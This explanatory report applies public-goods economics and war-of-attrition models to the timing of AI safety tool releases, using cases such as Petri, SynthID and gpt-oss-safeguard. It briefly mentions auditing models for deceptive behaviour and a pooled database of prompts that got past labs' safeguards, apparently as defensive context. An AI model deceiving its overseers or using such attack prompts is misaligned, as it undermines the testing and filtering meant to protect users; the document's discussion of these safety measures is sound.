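# When Rival AI Developers Release Safety Tools: Timing, Free-Riding and Subsidies

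## Safety tools, rival developers and what release means

A safety tool is software, a model, a dataset or a method whose main use is to find, prevent or limit harm from AI systems. The tools one AI developer builds could also make its rivals' systems safer. A program that tests one company's model for deceptive behaviour can usually test a competitor's, and a filter that catches dangerous requests works for anyone who installs it. A developer that releases a tool, meaning it makes the tool available to others, bears the cost while its rivals share the benefit, so each may prefer that another go first. Public goods are things like street lighting that one person can use without leaving less for the next. We can use the economics of public goods to think about how long developers will wait to release their tools and whether a subsidy could shorten the wait.

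A lab with a working safety tool can publish it now, later or never. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced that choice with Safety Reasoner, an AI model it built for its own use to check its products' output against a written safety policy. On 29 October 2025, in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI announced two smaller models that work the same way and that anyone may download, modify and use. It kept Safety Reasoner itself in-house, but rivals got something close to it, since the internal tool did only marginally better on a public test set of chatbot queries. The release took months of work with ROOST, a nonprofit that promotes open-source tools for online safety, to find out what developers needed, test the models and write the documentation. OpenAI could have avoided this work by waiting for another company to publish something similar.

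### The main kinds of tool

Auditing software tests an AI model for bad behaviour, ideally before release. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), one AI model runs simulated conversations with the model under test, and another scores the transcripts for deception and other faults. Automation matters because engineers building each test scenario by hand can cover only a few of the ways a model might misbehave.

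Safeguard classifiers screen what users type and what the model produces, and flag unsafe material so that the developer can block it. Developers traditionally make one by labelling thousands of examples as safe or unsafe and training a program to tell them apart. The program is not given the written policy behind the labels. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy and the content together, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the model. But OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning through a policy takes time and computing power. OpenAI itself uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the doubtful cases and sends only those to Safety Reasoner.

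A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI system puts into the text, images or sound it generates, and a detector is a program that looks for that signal. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) explained how this works for text. When several words are equally likely to come next, the watermark tilts the model's choice in a pattern that serves as a key, and anyone with the key can test a passage for the pattern. Many companies also attach a signed label to the file, recording where it came from. A screenshot destroys this label. A watermark is more likely to survive but carries less information, as OpenAI noted in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The watermark and the detector are of little use separately, since a detector finds nothing until some developer has marked its output.

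Systems that find software flaws use an AI model to search program code for errors that an attacker could exploit, which gives the code's owners a chance to repair them. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that its first 50 or so partner organisations found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about two months, by the company's own count. An attacker could use the same ability, which makes such a system a dual-use tool and complicates any argument for releasing it quickly.

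### Forms of release

There are several arrangements between keeping a safety tool secret and offering it as a free download, and SynthID, the watermark developed by Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has been through most of them. Google first used it in-house, introducing it in 2023 and building it into its own products. *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (Richardson and Kohli, 2026) reports that SynthID had marked over 100 billion images and videos in those products by May 2026. Internal use does not count as release because it protects a lab's own customers and gives rivals nothing.

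Giving access to selected partners is the most cautious form of release. In *SynthID Detector*, Kohli (2025) announced a website that checks files for the SynthID watermark. Google opened it to early testers and put journalists, media professionals and researchers on a waiting list. Partners can be direct competitors. In May 2026, OpenAI began adding SynthID to the images its own systems generate, under a partnership with Google. The developer chooses who gets access and can, in principle, stop providing it at any point.

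A developer can also run the tool on its own computers and sell access to it. Customers send in a file and get back a verdict, but they don't receive the code. Google has done this for business customers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Eleven Labs, And More To Adopt Google’s SynthID Watermarking Technology* (2026) described a detection service on Google's cloud platform for uses such as fraud prevention and fact-checking, and InfoQ (2026) reported that organisations could register for early access.

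Publishing a tool's code or weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves) is the most complete form of release, because the developer cannot take it back. Google published the code of its text watermark in October 2024, and OpenAI published the weights of its two safeguard models under a licence that permits commercial use. Rivals can study how these tools work as well as use them.

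Some developers go on to give up control of the tool itself. Anthropic passed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, so that people outside the company would regard its results as neutral. The chip maker NVIDIA has done something similar at the level of an industry alliance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, NVIDIA published Model Risk Bench, a set of model-testing tools developed with Microsoft and other members of the alliance, and the alliance moved in September 2026 to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source projects. A lab may well hesitate to test its models with a competitor's software, and putting an independent organization in charge removes part of that objection.

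A safety tool's "release date" is therefore ambiguous. SynthID's could be October 2024, when the text code came out, May 2025, when the first testers got the detector, or May 2026, when OpenAI adopted the watermark. Anyone who claims that a tool came out late needs to specify which form of release they mean.

### Never built, released late, or left unused

Underprovision means supplying less of something, or supplying it later, than would bring the greatest total benefit to everyone affected. For safety tools, the term can refer to three different failures, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

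A safety tool may never get built. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review of the evidence on AI risks, points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. Companies may then have too little reason to pay for research that would reduce those harms. Research grants address this problem directly, while a bonus for publishing finished software helps only to the extent that labs start projects in the hope of earning it.

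A lab may have a working tool but release it late. Outsiders can rarely tell, because labs seldom announce when a tool first worked well enough to share. For Google's SynthID detector, the dates are unusually clear. Google showed it to testers in May 2025 and, as International Business Times reported in *Google Launches SynthID Detector Worldwide*, kept it to a small group for more than a year before opening it to the public. Whether that was late is still a matter of judgement. Google DeepMind, in *Google SynthID*, says that it used the interval to test the detector with journalists and media professionals and collect their feedback, and a detector that wrongly labels real photographs as fakes would also do harm.

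A tool may also be available but go unused. International Business Times noted that the public detector does not flag pictures from Meta's or Microsoft's generators, because those companies do not apply the watermark. A clean result therefore proves little about where a picture came from. One reason free tools go unused is that they still cost money to run. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. A smaller firm could download the published models for free and still decide that it cannot afford to run them on every conversation.

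Late release and slow adoption can be hard for outsiders to tell apart. Nearly three years passed between when Google introduced SynthID and when OpenAI decided to put it into images. The dates do not show whether Google was slow to offer the watermark or OpenAI was slow to want it. Paying Google to move faster would have helped only if Google had caused the delay.

### Why the worry runs the other way for products

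Critics of the competition between AI companies mostly complain that products come out too early. Bengio and colleagues describe how a firm that holds back a model for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Safety tools raise the opposite fear, that they will come out too late, and the same rivalry can cause both problems. A lab that delays a product misses the chance to take customers from its rivals. It loses little by delaying a free safety tool, because it can already use the tool in-house, and releasing it wins no customers and may strengthen the rivals who adopt it.

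The evidence for the two halves of this contrast is uneven. Bengio and colleagues discuss product releases and spending on risk reduction, but not when companies publish their safety tools. The claim that competition delays these tools is inferred from the incentives, and it applies only to tools that labs give away. A company that sells watermark detection has a commercial reason to release it before its rivals do.

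Mythos Preview can be considered both a product and a safety tool. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI models, described it as a general-purpose model that Anthropic kept from the public in April 2026 and gave to a restricted set of partners, on the ground that the software industry needed time to prepare. The same decision held back the product and gave a flaw-finding tool early to the people who had flaws to fix. The early arrival of a safety tool can also ease the pressure to rush a product. If a free auditing program cuts a month of testing to a week, a cautious firm gives up less by testing.

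### Some economic vocabulary

An externality is an effect of a decision on people who had no part in it and whom the decision-maker neither pays nor charges. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent. The victim is harmed, but the harm does not appear in the developer's accounts. Releasing a safety tool has a positive externality because rivals and their customers benefit without paying the lab that funded the release.

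V is what one lab gains from the tool's release, whichever lab releases it, valued at the date of release. For a lab that already uses the tool in-house, V covers only what release adds, such as fewer accidents at other companies that would damage trust in the whole industry, or improvements that outsiders send back. The releasing lab's direct cost, c, covers engineers' time, testing and documentation. As an invented example, suppose there are two labs, with V equal to 20 for each and c equal to 5, in any unit of money. If one lab releases the tool today, it gains 15 after its costs and the other lab gains 20.

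The social optimum is the outcome with the largest total benefit to everyone affected. Release today is worth 40 to the two labs combined and costs 5, for a net benefit of 35 plus whatever the public gains. This total is the same whichever lab pays. So as long as early release does no damage, the best outcome is for one lab to publish the tool as soon as it works.

Nothing guarantees that the labs will arrive there. Economists try to predict an equilibrium, which is a set of plans, one for each lab, such that no lab could do better by changing only its own plan. The term doesn't imply approval. If one lab is certain to release today, the other does best by doing nothing. If the other will never release, the first does best by releasing, since it gets 15 instead of zero. Those two plans are therefore an equilibrium. The same plans with the labs' roles swapped are also an equilibrium, and each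 lab would rather be the one that does nothing.

Delay matters because people and firms value a benefit less the longer they must wait for it. The yearly discount rate, r, measures how much less. If r is 0.1, a benefit of 20 is worth about 18 today if it arrives in a year and about 12 if it arrives in five. An AI lab might discount more steeply than most firms, since a tool that fits this year's models may not fit the next generation.

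No one can predict exactly when a lab will publish, so the theory uses a release rate, which is the probability per year that a lab releases the tool, given that no lab has yet done so. At a rate of 0.2, a lab has roughly a one-in-five chance of releasing the tool in any year that begins with it unreleased, and a lab on its own would take five years on average. If two labs each have that rate and act independently, the first release would come after about two and a half years on average.

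## Which safety tools are public goods, and why too few may be supplied

A good is non-rival if one party's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. Software is an example, because many people can run complete copies of the same program. A good is non-excludable if the supplier has no affordable way to keep out people who haven't paid. A public good is both non-rival and non-excludable. Economists call a good that is non-rival but excludable, such as a subscription television channel, a club good. The supplier of a club good can charge for access, and so has a commercial reason to supply it.

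### Four hard cases

An open auditing tool such as Petri is close to a pure public good. Anyone can copy the code, and copying it leaves no less for other users. But running an audit takes computing power and staff time, which are rival, so each lab still has to pay for its own audits. Published tests can also become less informative, because outsiders learn little from a good score if the developer trained its model to pass.

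A classifier that a company runs on its own servers and sells by the request fails both tests for a public good. The company can cut off anyone who stops paying, and computing power used for one customer's request is not available for another's. Even so, some of the benefit reaches people who pay nothing. When the classifier prevents a scandal at one AI company, that company's competitors also avoid the public anger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes an industry's shared reputation as a public good. Customers often find it easier to judge a whole industry than a single product, so a careless firm benefits from its competitors' caution.

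The owner of a watermark detector decides how excludable it is. Google could keep its SynthID website behind a waiting list, but it can't take back the text watermarking code it published. It is harder to say whether a detector is rival. An honest user who checks a photograph doesn't make the detector less useful to others. But a forger with unlimited access can keep editing a fake until the detector no longer finds the mark, and every fake that gets through makes the detector less useful to everyone else.

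The last case is a shared database of attacks, in which labs pool the prompts that have got past their safeguards. Copying an entry costs almost nothing, but the members can shut out non-members, so the database is a club good. Members have good reason to restrict access, since an attacker could use the list as a manual. A member can still free-ride by reading everything and contributing little, and may well do so because each entry it adds reveals a weakness in its own product. The club can respond by admitting only labs that contribute.

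### How separate efforts combine

Suppose three labs put 2, 5 and 9 units of effort into safety. Their protection depends on how these efforts combine. If the efforts add up (summation), the labs have 16 units of protection. If only the largest effort counts (best-shot), they have 9. If only the smallest counts (weakest-link), they have 2. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had traditionally assumed summation, although the other two rules also matter in practice. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied all three rules to computer systems and illustrated them with city walls. A city's defence might depend on the builders' combined work on one wall, on the wall's lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the highest one.

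An auditing program or a safety classifier is close to a best-shot good, because once one lab publishes a good one, the others can copy it and gain little from writing a worse one. A database of attacks is a summation good, and so is a search for software flaws, as long as the contributors don't keep finding the same things.

Using these tools is often a weakest-link problem. Someone who wants help with a crime can try one chatbot after another until one answers, so the company with the laxest filter determines how well the public is protected. Watermark detectors have a similar weakness as long as some image generators don't mark their output. The same tool can therefore be best-shot when labs build it and weakest-link when they decide whether to adopt it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that adoption is a large part of the problem.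 It says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

Varian worked out what self-interested parties would do under each rule. In his model, each party chooses how much effort to put into a system that either works or fails. More effort makes success more likely, with diminishing returns. When success depends on the sum of their efforts, only the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost contributes. That party stops when another unit of effort would cost it more than it would gain. It ignores what the others would gain, so total effort always falls short of the optimum.

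The lab that does the work may also be the one with higher costs. If a working system is worth 12 to one lab and 4 to another, and a unit of effort costs them 2 and 1 respectively, the first lab has the higher ratio of value to cost, 6 against 4. It therefore does all the work, at twice what it would have cost the other lab. The shortfall also grows with the number of beneficiaries, because adding identical labs leaves total effort unchanged while raising the amount that would be best for the group.

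Under the weakest-link rule, no party gains by being more careful than the least careful one. Each therefore matches the lowest effort, and many levels of effort can be stable, including none at all. Varian thinks the parties are likely to settle on the highest stable level, since they all prefer it. If they are identical, that level is also the social optimum, so there is no underprovision. Real labs differ, though, so the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone. The larger the group, the lower that ratio is likely to be. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, found that when each party knows only its own costs, even the best of the possible outcomes is inefficient.

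Varian treats best-shot goods like summation goods, with one party doing all the work. But Cornes (2007) notes that goods near the best-shot end typically have several equilibria. The earlier two-lab example has two equilibria, with a different lab releasing the tool in each.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly confirmed these models' predictions under all three rules when participants moved in turn and could see what others had done. When participants chose at the same time, they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal. AI labs rarely know what their rivals are about to publish, so their situation is probably closer to the simultaneous version.

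The three rules also call for different remedies. Varian shows that when efforts add up, a court or regulator can get the right amount of effort by making the party that can prevent failures most cheaply pay for the losses those failures cause others. This doesn't always work for a weakest-link good, where the court has to set a minimum standard of care and charge only the parties that fall below it. A grant for better filtering software would likewise achieve little if the laxest company never installed it.

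### The underprovision argument

The standard theory of voluntary contributions comes from *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986), by the economists Bergstrom, Blume and Varian. Each person in their model decides how much to give while taking everyone else's contribution as fixed. Applied to a safety tool that a lab either builds and publishes or doesn't, the argument has four premises:

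1. Once a lab publishes the tool, its rivals can use it without paying.
2. Each lab compares the cost of the tool with its own gain and ignores the gains of others.
3. The labs can't make a binding agreement to share the cost.
4. No single lab would gain enough to cover the cost, although the labs together would.

If all four hold, nobody builds the tool.

Suppose four labs would each gain 3 from a tool that costs 5 to build. A lab that built it alone would lose 2, so none does. Together, the four labs would gain 12 from the tool, or 7 after its cost. If they split the cost equally, each would pay 1.25 and come out 1.75 ahead. But a lab that expected the other three to build the tool anyway would do better to pay nothing and keep the full 3. The deal therefore works only if the labs can commit to it, for instance by agreeing that nobody builds the tool unless all four pay.

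Now suppose that one of the four labs would gain 6. It builds the tool by itself, for a net gain of 1 after paying the cost of 5, and the other three each gain 3 for free. The total gain is 15, or 10 after the cost. Sharing the cost differently might be fairer but wouldn't raise the total. The tool gets built because one lab benefits enough to pay for it alone, which could happen often in an industry with a few very large companies.

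This is only a partial answer, because most tools can vary in quality. Suppose the large lab could spend another 5 to improve its tool, and every lab would then gain a further 3. The improvement would be worth 12 to the group, but the large lab would gain only 3 for the 5 it spent, so it leaves the tool as it is. The example also assumes that the lab has to publish the tool to get its 6. If it could gain as much by using the tool in-house, it would still build the tool but would have no reason to share it.

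### Can safety sell products?

A lab may gain more from its own safety work than the argument suggests, because customers want products that work. Trout gives the example of hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. They cause accidents and put off paying customers, so any company that solved the problem would have a large advantage over its rivals. More generally, research that makes a product safer is hard to separate from research that makes it better. Competition should therefore lead labs to fund a good deal of safety work, at least where accidents are frequent and customers can see them.

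Trout doesn't think this extends to catastrophes. A company that reduces the chance of a very rare disaster has little to show its customers, and a start-up under pressure to raise its revenue can't wait decades for the benefit. He makes a similar distinction within safety research. Companies have put a lot of work into refining established training methods, which improve their products. Exploratory research has high upfront costs, and other companies can use the results, so he suspects the industry does too little of it. Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, and he argues for compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in the conclusion. He states that his employer did not fund the research.

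The nuclear industry offers some evidence that competitors can pay for a public good together. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American operators realised that an accident at any plant would damage all of them. They set up an institute that inspects plants and collects good practice. Operators must belong to it to buy insurance from the industry's mutual insurer, which also uses the inspections when it sets premiums. Trout regards this as an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But the industry acted only after a serious accident, and federal regulators could still revoke an operator's licence if pressure from its peers failed.

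### When public supply displaces private effort

If labs supply too little, a government or charity could pay for the tool, but the labs may then do less. In Varian's summation model, the party doing the work aims for a certain total. If it would have supplied 10 units and an outsider supplies 4, it cuts its own effort to 6 and the total doesn't change. The outsider raises the total only if it supplies more than 10.

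Bergstrom, Blume and Varian reached a similar result for public goods in general. If a government funds a public good by taxing only people who already contribute, and takes no more from each person than they were giving, private contributions fall by exactly as much as the government adds. If it taxes people who weren't contributing, the total goes up. In the four-lab example, a funder that paid for the basic tool would give the group something new if every lab gained 3. If one lab gained 6, the funder would only replace money that lab would have spent anyway. The funder could avoid this by paying for the improved version, which no lab would have built.

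### A model of safety spending in a supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models both displacement and competition. One company provides a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and several competing firms build it into their services. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves them money, but it sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency then loses reputation or faces a penalty. The provider and the agencies can both make these mistakes rarer by paying for more safety training. The provider's training benefits every agency, while an agency's own training benefits only that agency.

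The provider moves first and decides how much to spend on safety. It then negotiates a fee with each firm separately. Each firm next decides how much safety training to add, and finally how much to sell. All of them maximise profit. The provider doesn't pay for accidents in the main version of the model, but it still cares about safety because firms will pay more for a safer system. Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike and that more training data makes accidents rarer, though each addition helps less than the last. He also assumes that the AI is useful, but not so useful that one firm could drive the rest out of business with it. The model deals with everyday errors and leaves out catastrophic risks.

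Each firm has a target amount of safety data, *k*ₘ, beyond which more data would cost more than it saved. If the provider trains on *n* examples, these are worth only *n*^ρ of the firm's own, where ρ is a number between 0 and 1, because general data suits the firm's particular business less well. The firm makes up the difference itself:

*k* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^ρ)

Suppose the target is 100 and ρ is 0.5. If the provider uses 900 examples, they count as 30 and each firm adds 70. If the provider uses 3,600, they count as 60 and each firm adds only 40. Total safety is 100 in both cases. The firms stop spending altogether when the provider reaches 10,000 examples. Extra spending by the provider makes their services safer only beyond that point, though it never makes them less safe.

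For a given amount of provider training, competition makes the firms spend more on safety. A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can win sales from its rivals. Those sales are a loss to the rivals, and the industry would make more money if every firm spent less. The effect depends on the number of firms, *m*, and on how similar their products are, which Tsoy measures by γ, between 0 and 1. His formulas imply that a firm's profit is (2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ) times as sensitive to its own costs as the industry's total profit is. With four firms and γ at 0.5, the ratio is 2. If doubling the data also halves the cost of accidents, each firm aims for about 41% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

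Firms can spend more on safety than is best for the industry and still spend too little once customers are counted. When Tsoy adds the benefit to customers of cheaper services, the best level of safety rises. In the four-firm example, the firms fall about 6% short of that level, and they would exceed it only if γ were above two-thirds. This measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers. Tsoy considers that harm in an appendix and finds that including it could raise or lower the best level, because a safer chatbot also sells more, which creates more occasions for an accident.

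More competition doesn't always increase safety, either. Each additional firm takes sales from the others, so they gain less from safety spending and lower their safety targets. The provider, however, spends more on safety when it has more customers. In a large enough market, it may spend so much that the firms spend nothing on it themselves.

The public-good problem lies with the provider, because its training helps all the firms but it recovers only part of the benefit in fees. It uses a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit if it has half the bargaining power, the firms pay by subscription, ρ is 0.5, and the firms still add training of their own. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone. As long as the firms make up the difference themselves, the shortfall leads to duplicated work but doesn't make the product less safe.

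Tsoy also looks at regulation, assuming perfect enforcement. In the model, a legal minimum for safety never lowers total investment, but a very strict one could lead firms to give up the AI or the provider to leave the market. Subsidising the firms raises total safety if they are still investing, but if they have stopped, the subsidy has to go to the provider.

In Tsoy's model, which is about training data, the provider sells to the firms it helps and doesn't compete with them. A lab that gives a safety tool to its rivals collects no fee, so it lacks the provider's main reason to invest. The displacement result applies more readily to safety tools. A good free tool may lead the labs that adopt it to cut back on their own safety work.

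### How strong is the evidence?

Bengio and colleagues include market failure among the obstacles to managing AI risks. They reason that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when the harm is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace. Liability law could correct this by making companies pay for the harm they cause, but Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing rules can do so. A harmful result may involve the model's developer, the company that built an application on it and the user, and outsiders don't have full information about how each managed the risk. Governments may face the same pressure as companies if they believe that safety measures would slow their own AI industry and that other countries won't adopt similar ones.

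This argument rests mostly on incentives, and Bengio and colleagues make it cautiously, writing that market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between what companies want and what society needs. Their example of AI-made sexual images shows that outsiders get hurt, but not how much the developer spent on prevention or should have spent, and they give no figures for either when they discuss market failure. They report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models, so companies supply some safety measures even where the law doesn't require them. There is little evidence so far on how well such voluntary measures work in the long run.

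Trout comes closer to measuring a shortfall. He cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts said safety research should have higher priority than it does. The share who wanted "much more" priority was smaller when the question listed biased decisions by AI systems as an example of a safety problem, and Trout concludes that work on catastrophic risks is the most neglected. But the respondents gave their opinion of the field's priorities without comparing the costs and benefits of particular tools, and the survey can't distinguish tools that nobody built from tools that labs built and kept to themselves.

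## Waiting for a rival to release first

Some jobs need only one person, and everyone would rather someone else did them. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, give the example of a baby crying at night. One parent has to get up, but both lie awake until one of them does. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, had already studied such problems as a waiting game. Economists call it a war of attrition because each party holds out, hoping another will give in first.

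Releasing a safety tool fits this pattern if every lab has a working version, one release would serve them all, and the releasing lab bears the whole cost. To keep the calculation simple, suppose also that the labs are identical and know each other's costs and benefits, and that the first to release neither loses its lead over rivals nor earns a reward. Neither paper deals with software, so applying the theory to AI labs is an extrapolation.

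### How long identical labs wait

In the running example, with *V* at 20 and *c* at 5, a lab that releases today gains 15. If it knew that its rival would release in a year, it would wait, because a free tool in a year is worth about 18 today. It would wait for any certain release less than about 2.9 years away. Two labs that behave alike therefore can't have predictable release dates. If both planned to release in June, either could do better by waiting until July and using the other's free tool.

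Each lab's release date has to be uncertain enough that its rivals do equally well by releasing now or waiting. Suppose a lab considers waiting one more month before releasing. It loses a month's interest on its net gain of 15, which is 0.125 at a yearly rate of 0.1. If another lab releases during that month, it saves the release cost of 5. The loss equals the expected saving when the chance of another lab releasing that month is 2.5%, or about 30% a year. The lab would wait if the chance were higher and release at once if it were lower.

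For *n* labs that each release at the rate λ, a lab's rivals have a combined rate of (*n* − 1)λ. The lab is indifferent between releasing and waiting when

(*n* − 1)λ*c* = *r*(*V* − *c*), so λ = *r*(*V* − *c*) / ((*n* − 1)*c*).

Li (2026), in *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values*, derives the same condition for a more general game. With two labs, each has a release rate of 0.3 per year, so their combined rate is 0.6 per year and the average wait is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67 years.

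| Number of labs | Release rate of each lab | Average wait (years) | Share of the tool's value lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.67 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.075 | 2.67 | 21% |
| 10 | 0.033 | 3.00 | 23% |
| Very many | close to 0 | 3.33 | 25% |

The wait for the first release is longer when there are more labs, even though more labs could release. A lab is willing to wait only if its rivals' combined release rate is 0.3, however many rivals it has. With two labs, each releases at a rate of 0.3, for a total of 0.6. With a hundred labs, each lab adds very little to its rivals' combined rate, so the total is barely above 0.3 and the first release takes longer to arrive.

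More realistically, the release rate describes what a lab's rivals can predict, since labs don't choose release dates at random. The date may depend on when an engineer becomes free or which manager wins an argument, and rivals can't see either.

As before, if one lab released immediately, the two labs would gain 35 between them. In the waiting game, each lab can expect to gain only 15, the same as it would get by releasing today, because a lab that is indifferent between releasing now and waiting must expect the same gain from both. On average, the loss from delay cancels out the extra benefit of possibly free-riding.

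The labs' total loss is therefore (*n* − 1)*c*, which is 5 for two labs and 20 for five. This is the same loss as if every lab had paid to release its own copy of the tool. If the public would gain 1,000 from the tool, the delay between two labs would also destroy about 143 of that gain, which neither lab would take into account.

If the cost of release, *c*, doubles to 10, the average wait for two labs triples to five years. If *V* doubles to 40 instead, the wait falls to about nine months. Impatient labs release sooner because they lose more from each year of delay. Doubling the discount rate halves the wait, but the labs still lose 14% of the tool's value because the greater yearly loss offsets the shorter wait.

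### Letting one lab go first

The game also has equilibria without delay, like the two in the earlier two-lab example, where one lab releases today and the other relies on it. Bilodeau and Slivinski show that for every member of the group, whatever its costs, there is an equilibrium in which that member does the job immediately, as long as it would rather do the job than go without.

But the labs have to agree on which one goes first, and the basic game doesn't determine that. Game theorists often narrow down a set of equilibria by asking which would survive if players occasionally made mistakes. According to Bilodeau and Slivinski, that test doesn't rule out any of these outcomes. A player who expects to free-ride will usually keep waiting even if there is a small chance that the designated volunteer won't act.

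The paper resolves this standoff by assuming that the benefit doesn't last forever. Suppose a tool will be useful for ten years and is worth 2 a year to each of two labs. Releasing it costs Lab A 4 and Lab B 5. B stops being willing to release when about 2.9 years remain, and A when about 2.2 years remain, because too little time is left to earn back the cost. Between those two dates, only A might still release, so it does so rather than go without the benefit. Shortly before that period, B won't release because it expects A to do so soon. A can foresee B's refusal, so it would release then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier point, back to the first day, so A releases at once.

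In general, the volunteer is the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost. This is also the party that does all the work in Varian's model of combined effort. If the ratios are equal, the volunteer is the most impatient party or the one that will benefit for longest. How well each lab would do the job doesn't affect which one volunteers, as long as every lab would rather leave it to a rival. If a lab would rather release its own tool than see a rival's adopted, the labs may instead race to release first.

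AI tools do go out of date, so a limited useful life is a reasonable assumption. But in the example, it also means that neither lab would release a tool with less than 2.2 years of use left. The argument further requires each lab to know exactly when its rival would give up, and to trust the rival to reason through every step. A difference of 1 in the cost of release decides the outcome, and a lab could easily misjudge a competitor's costs by more than that.

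### When each lab knows only its own cost

Bliss and Nalebuff assumed that everyone values the good equally but that each person's cost of providing it is known only to them. Each person then chooses a definite waiting time, with no need to randomize, and those with higher costs wait longer. The release date still looks random to outsiders, because they don't know the costs.

Delay is useful in this version of the game, where Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg describe it as a coordination device that leaves the job to the player with the lowest cost, so that nobody else spends anything. In the example with identical labs, delay achieved nothing because the total cost was the same whichever lab paid.

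Group size also has a different effect, because adding a lab still gives the others more reason to wait but makes it more likely that some lab can release the tool at low cost. As Li explains, Bliss and Nalebuff found that the share of the value lost in a very large group approaches the lowest possible cost divided by the value of the good. If no lab's cost can be below 5 and the tool is worth 20, the loss approaches 25%, the same limit as for identical labs. If costs can go as low as 1, it approaches 5%. The loss disappears only if some members might be able to provide the good at no cost.

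So more labs don't always make the delay worse. Li also describes a case where the number of labs doesn't affect the expected loss. Suppose every lab's release cost is 5, but the tool's value to each lab is private and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. The expected loss is then 25% of the tool's value, whether there are two labs or fifty. That figure includes the chance that no lab values the tool enough to release it, which is 1 in 16 with two labs.

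The favourable result holds in the limit of very large groups, so it may be a poor guide to AI, where only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. Release is also rarely close to free. OpenAI's safeguard models took months of testing and documentation with an outside partner.

Private information doesn't always settle who goes first, either. In *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, Nalebuff and Riley (1985) studied two animals competing for food or territory, each of which knows how much it values the prize but not how much its rival does. They found a continuous range of equilibria, including some in which one type of animal almost always holds out and the other almost always backs down, even if they differ only in something irrelevant such as colour. By analogy, a smaller lab might always release first simply because everyone expects it to.

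The range of equilibria shrinks to one if there is some chance that a contestant will never give in. Kambe's *An N-person war of attrition with the possibility of a noncompromising type* also finds a unique equilibrium for larger groups under this assumption. Its leading example is the choice of a volunteer. The assumption seems reasonable for AI labs, because a lab can seldom rule out that a rival has decided never to share a particular tool.

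### When the labs differ

If everyone knows the labs' costs and values, the equilibrium with uncertain dates oddly makes the lab that values the tool less more likely to release it. Suppose the tool is worth 40 to Lab A and 20 to Lab B, and costs either of them 5 to release. A loses more from delay, so it will wait only if B is likely to release soon. B's release rate must therefore be 0.7, while A's is 0.3, so B is the one that releases the tool 70% of the time.

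This reverses when the values are private and some labs might never release. In Li's model, a lab that values the tool more never releases later than it would with a lower value. Lower costs and greater impatience also make a lab release earlier than an otherwise similar rival. If other labs think one lab is likely to value the tool highly, they wait longer for it to act, so that lab has less to gain by waiting. A lab would therefore have some reason to hide its enthusiasm for a tool it hoped a rival would release.

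To see how this plays out, take three labs with a release cost of 5 each. Everyone knows that the tool is worth up to 40 to Lab A, up to 20 to Lab B and up to 10 to Lab C, with every value from zero to the maximum equally likely. Only the lab itself knows its actual value. Li's formulas imply the following sequence:

1. Lab A releases immediately if its value is above 20, which happens half the time.
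2. Otherwise, A and B wait each other out for about four years. The one with the higher value releases first if that value is above 10.
3. Lab C does nothing during those four years, even if the tool is worth the full 10 to it. It becomes a possible releaser only after that, and there is a 1 in 8 chance that the tool is still unreleased by then.

The combined release rate falls from 0.6 a year just after the start to 0.2 just before C joins. The keenest labs release early, so a long wait without a release suggests that the remaining labs care less. When C joins, the rate falls again to 0.15, because A and B slow down by more than C adds. If real labs behave this way, a tool that has gone unreleased for several years is less likely to come out in the next year than one that has just been finished.

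Making a lab care more about the tool doesn't always bring the release forward. In one of Li's numerical examples with three players, doubling the least interested player's maximum possible gain raised the expected share of value left after the delay from 0.426 to 0.463. With a different distribution of values, the same change lowered it from 0.821 to 0.805, because the other players relied on the player whose potential gain had increased. Raising the potential gain of the player with the highest maximum is more reliable, because in this family of examples it makes an immediate release more likely and gives nobody a reason to wait longer.

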